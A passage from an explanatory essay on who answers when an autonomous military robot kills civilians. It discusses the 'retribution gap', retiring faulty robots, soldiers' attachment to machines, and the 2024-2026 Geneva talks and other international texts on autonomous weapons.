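All these studies used imagined cases or low-stakes tasks, so none tested how an investigating officer, a military judge or a grieving parent would assign blame after a real killing.

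### Is scrapping the robot a punishment?

Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but no one deserves it. He thinks this gap is harder to deal with than a lack of compensation, because an insurance fund can pay victims even when no one is guilty. He was writing mainly about civilian robots, but the relatives in the minibus case could easily be in the same position.

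One reply is that no such gap exists, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts the logic but worries about what people will do with their unsatisfied anger, including whether they will look for a scapegoat. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), Steven Kraaijeveld argues that the desire for retribution does not justify punishing anyone when there is no clear culprit, and that people should learn to control that desire. This is sound advice for a court, but it would be hard to give to the parents of the children in the minibus.

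The Army could offer to destroy the robot instead. Danaher recalls a scene in the British comedy *Fawlty Towers* in which Basil Fawlty beats his broken-down car with a branch. Watching a crusher flatten the robot might give the relatives some of the same relief. Crushing the robot would not punish it, because it has no feelings and no idea what it did. Danaher also warns that a company could design robots to look human enough to attract the blame the company deserves.

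Until 1846, if a cart or horse killed someone, a jury could declare it a deodand under English law, and its owner had to give it up or pay its value. By the 1840s, juries were using this rule against railway companies. The penalty fell on the owner, who could learn from it. By contrast, scrapping one ground robot would cost the Army very little, and taxpayers would pay for its replacement.

Retirement is better at preventing another death, as long as it covers every robot with the same fault. But it does not require anyone to admit a mistake. An army could withdraw the whole model within a day, prevent every future shooting of this kind, and never tell the relatives whose decision it was to accept an error rate of one in 50.

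Withdrawing a model from service could make it harder to find out who was responsible. Officials can then say the problem is solved, and there is less pressure to finish the investigation. If they have also crushed the robot, they may have destroyed its memory too.

Retiring a robot can still express disapproval, as long as the army gives the reason in public. A minister would do part of what Schwarz asks for by announcing that the model was leaving service because it had killed a family, and by naming the decisions that led to the shooting. If the announcement left out the killings, as the statement on Watchkeeper left out the crashes, the relatives would learn only that the army had found something cheaper or newer.

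### Soldiers who want their robot back

Some soldiers would feel the loss of a robot more than the robot could. For research published in 2013, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 members of American military bomb-disposal teams. Some had named their robots, and some said they felt angry or sad when one was destroyed. They still called the robots tools and said their feelings did not affect how they used them.

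In 2007 The Washington Post reported that a bomb-disposal soldier in Iraq had brought a wrecked robot called Scooby-Doo to a repair shop. The robot was beyond repair, and the soldier did not want a new one. The newspaper also described a test in Arizona of a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stepping on them. The robot kept crawling after losing most of its legs, until the colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane.

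These reactions are a problem for Sparrow's account of punishment. He suggests that a machine would have to make us feel sympathy or grief before we could take its suffering seriously. Soldiers already feel something like grief for machines that plainly cannot suffer, so such feelings are poor evidence that a robot is suffering.

The evidence of attachment is limited, because the sample was only 23 people and people don't always judge well whether their feelings affect their work. It also concerns bomb-disposal robots, which save their users' lives, often over many missions with the same team. A pilot who loses several exploding drones a day has little time to become attached to any of them.

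Attachment could still affect what happens after an accident. A team that credits a robot with saving its members' lives may play down a fault, or press for a repair when replacing the robot would be safer. The team should give evidence about how the robot behaved, but someone who has never worked with the robot should decide whether it goes back to the team.

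## Would the international rules under discussion settle who answers?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have been discussing one in Geneva since 2014, but the texts so far would let each state decide which of its people answers for a robot's mistake.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

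Since 2017, most of the work has taken place in an expert group, where government delegations negotiate the text. From 2024 to 2026 the group's job was to agree on "elements of an instrument", the possible contents of a future agreement that might or might not be binding. It met for 30 days under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026.

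The report defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do. Before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch explained that the group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose and had not accepted them, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. An Altius drone that can choose its own targets would therefore seem to count as autonomous even if its crew never lets it choose them. This definition is stricter than Directive 3000.09, under which the need for senior review can depend on how the department intends the weapon to work.

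### What the text asks of states

The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, covered responsibility in some detail.

| Passage in the December draft | Does it name a responsible person? | What must or should the state do? | Is this already law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | No, it mentions only "those responsible for their use" | It should limit the targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and make sure the weapon can be deactivated in time or can disable itself | Partly; the law limits attacks but does not list these measures |
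| Responsibility | No | Nothing specific | Yes |
| Accountability | No, but it calls for a responsible human chain of command | It must ensure that individuals are accountable | Largely, because the passage refers to existing obligations |
| Training | No | It should teach personnel the instructions and what the weapon can and cannot do | Partly; states must already teach their troops the law of war |
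| Investigation | No | It must have effective internal means to investigate, report and act on possible violations | Largely; states must already suppress violations |

Even the passages that use the word "must" do not create new duties. Türkiye stated for the record that it read them as reflecting only each state's existing obligations, and France reminded the other delegations that the text was not a treaty.

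The passage on responsibility is the least useful of the five. It provides that people and states remain responsible because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The expert group already agreed on almost the same sentence in 2019. The passage rules out blaming the robot for the minibus shooting, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the sergeant, the commander, the official or the developer should answer for it.

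The passage on accountability goes further by requiring the state to ensure that individuals answer for how they use the weapon, but it refers back to existing obligations under the law of war. If the shooting was an accident and nobody broke that law, the army could comply without holding anyone to account. In den Bosch distinguished the people who control a weapon from those in the wider chain of command, according to another United Nations transcript. Those two categories fit the sergeant and the battalion commander fairly well, but they do not settle which of them answers for what.

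The draft rule on human control weakened over time. A version from November 2024 would have prohibited weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A year later, the draft called such control "needed" and listed ways states should ensure it.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control over the weapon. This is right about the sergeant, because an army could put him in a clear chain of command and still give him only two seconds to recognise a minibus. It is less convincing about the commander, who can be responsible for choosing the road without controlling each shot.

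### What the group cut in its last week

The adopted report still requires human control and judgement, but only to ensure compliance with the law of war. The December draft had referred to international law in general. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group also removed references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. The removal of design and development matters for the official and the developer in the minibus case, because they made their decisions before the robot reached the road.

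The report also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability would have been especially useful to investigators after an accident.

In den Bosch explained some earlier changes on 3 September. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had reduced one paragraph, apparently the one on investigations, to its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". He also changed a requirement that people understand a weapon's effects to a requirement that the effects can be understood, because understanding is hard to guarantee. That is realistic, but an army could arguably meet the new requirement by providing a good manual, even if the sergeant had never read it.

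The same day, In den Bosch deleted the only paragraph on getting rid of weapons. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. They could keep the smallest number they needed for training and for developing countermeasures, and had to destroy these once they no longer needed them. He said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Cuba and New Zealand regretted the deletion.

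The lost paragraph would not have forced many robots out of service, because it covered only weapons that could never be used lawfully. A robot that mistakes one minibus in 50 for a troop carrier might still be lawful on a road with no civilian traffic. An army could have kept that robot in service and promised to use it more carefully.

### The mandate of November 2026

The expert group left the next step to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva that November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

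Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will also recommend its legal status. The result could be a binding protocol, voluntary rules or nothing, since the parties must again agree by consensus. Anews quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying that the path to a binding instrument is "still open". The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026.

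The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a September meeting at which Austria argued for a treaty. Austria said that technology was moving too fast for more open-ended discussion, and that different national interpretations could undermine the law. Another mandate only to discuss the issue would not resolve disagreements that remained after ten years of discussion. The November mandate is better than Austria feared because it gives the group something definite to produce, but it does not commit anyone to a treaty.

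Russia told the same meeting that existing law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing reason for more restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does to civilians. It accepts that humans must control such weapons, but wants each state to choose the method. If Ukraine's account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, the strike counts against that approach.

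The American position is partly about legal accuracy. On 3 September the US delegate asked the group to state existing law correctly and to mark clearly anything that was not law, since the states present were parties to different treaties. This is a fair request from a country that has not ratified Additional Protocol I. But the US objection to a binding treaty is older and goes beyond legal accuracy. In 2021 the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, arguing that this was the best way to encourage responsible behaviour.

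The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a serious risk of attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The weapons might also spread to police forces and criminals.

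The only objects the Red Cross would allow autonomous weapons to attack are those that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To show the risk with other objects, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before a weapon strikes it. This rule would have excluded the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target. It would not have saved the family in the minibus, because the robot was searching for troop carriers, which are military by nature, and mistook the minibus for one. The Red Cross's demand that weapons be predictable and reliable is more relevant to that case, but the expert group dropped it.

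After the conference, the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a vote in New York. In autumn 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, with 163 states in favour. Only about 100 states supported binding rules in Geneva. The Assembly has more members than the convention, and some of the 163 may want voluntary rules, which would help explain the difference.

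The committee's vote is not binding. But the Assembly decides by majority, so it could start negotiations that no single state could block. It did this for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way might be much stronger than anything states can agree on in Geneva, but it might not apply to the armies with the most robots.

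### Promises outside the convention

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. It covers all military AI, including unarmed robots that the Geneva text leaves out. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses, and personnel should have enough training to understand a system's limits and avoid relying on it too much.

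The declaration also calls for states to have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is the closest it comes to a rule on withdrawal, but it doesn't require anyone to stop such a system, and it doesn't specify who may turn it back on.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar promises. The first, in The Hague in 2023, ended with a general call to action that both the United States and China supported. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" with the familiar statement that responsibility can never pass to machines. About 60 states endorsed it, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

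These promises can still be useful, because an army's own lawyers, legislators and allies can hold it to what it promised, such as training its operators and keeping an off switch. But a state that breaks such a promise owes nobody anything, and it can withdraw from the promise without notice.

### Would the army have to take the robot off the road?

If the army in the minibus case had accepted all of these texts, it would have to be able to switch the robot off, but it would not have to keep it off until somebody had found the fault. Existing law would forbid the army to use the robot where the robot could not tell civilians from soldiers, but the army itself would usually judge whether the robot could.

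The December draft would call for a new legal review if engineers changed how the robot identified targets, but that provision would not apply if the army returned the robot to service with the same software.

If the shooting might have been a violation, the army would have to investigate it but would not have to publish anything. The December draft calls for "internal mechanisms", and "reporting" could simply mean a report to a superior. An inquiry as secret as South Africa's after Lohatlha could satisfy the draft. The shorter passage in the adopted report is unlikely to require more, given the chair's reason for shortening it.

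None of the international texts under discussion would require the army to name the person who approved the robot's return to service. The American and British rules on accepting risk already go further, at least inside the government, because they require a particular official to sign for the risk or own the safety case.

Making the September report binding would change little of this. A treaty with the same contents would still let a state choose whom to hold responsible without disclosing its choice. Diplomats have nonetheless spent much of their energy disputing whether the rules should have legal force.

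The convention has produced much more exact rules before. Its 1996 protocol on mines requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves, with no more than one in 1,000 still working after 120 days. Parties must also report every year on how they are carrying out the protocol. The United States and Russia accepted it.

A protocol on autonomous weapons could be equally specific. After a suspected unlawful attack, it could require a state to suspend every robot with the same software as the one involved until a named official outside the unit had approved their return to service in writing. The state would then have to publish the official's name and a summary of the reasons. The technical findings could stay secret, since governments would object, often rightly, that details of a fault could help an enemy exploit it. Publishing the official's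 name would seldom carry that risk.
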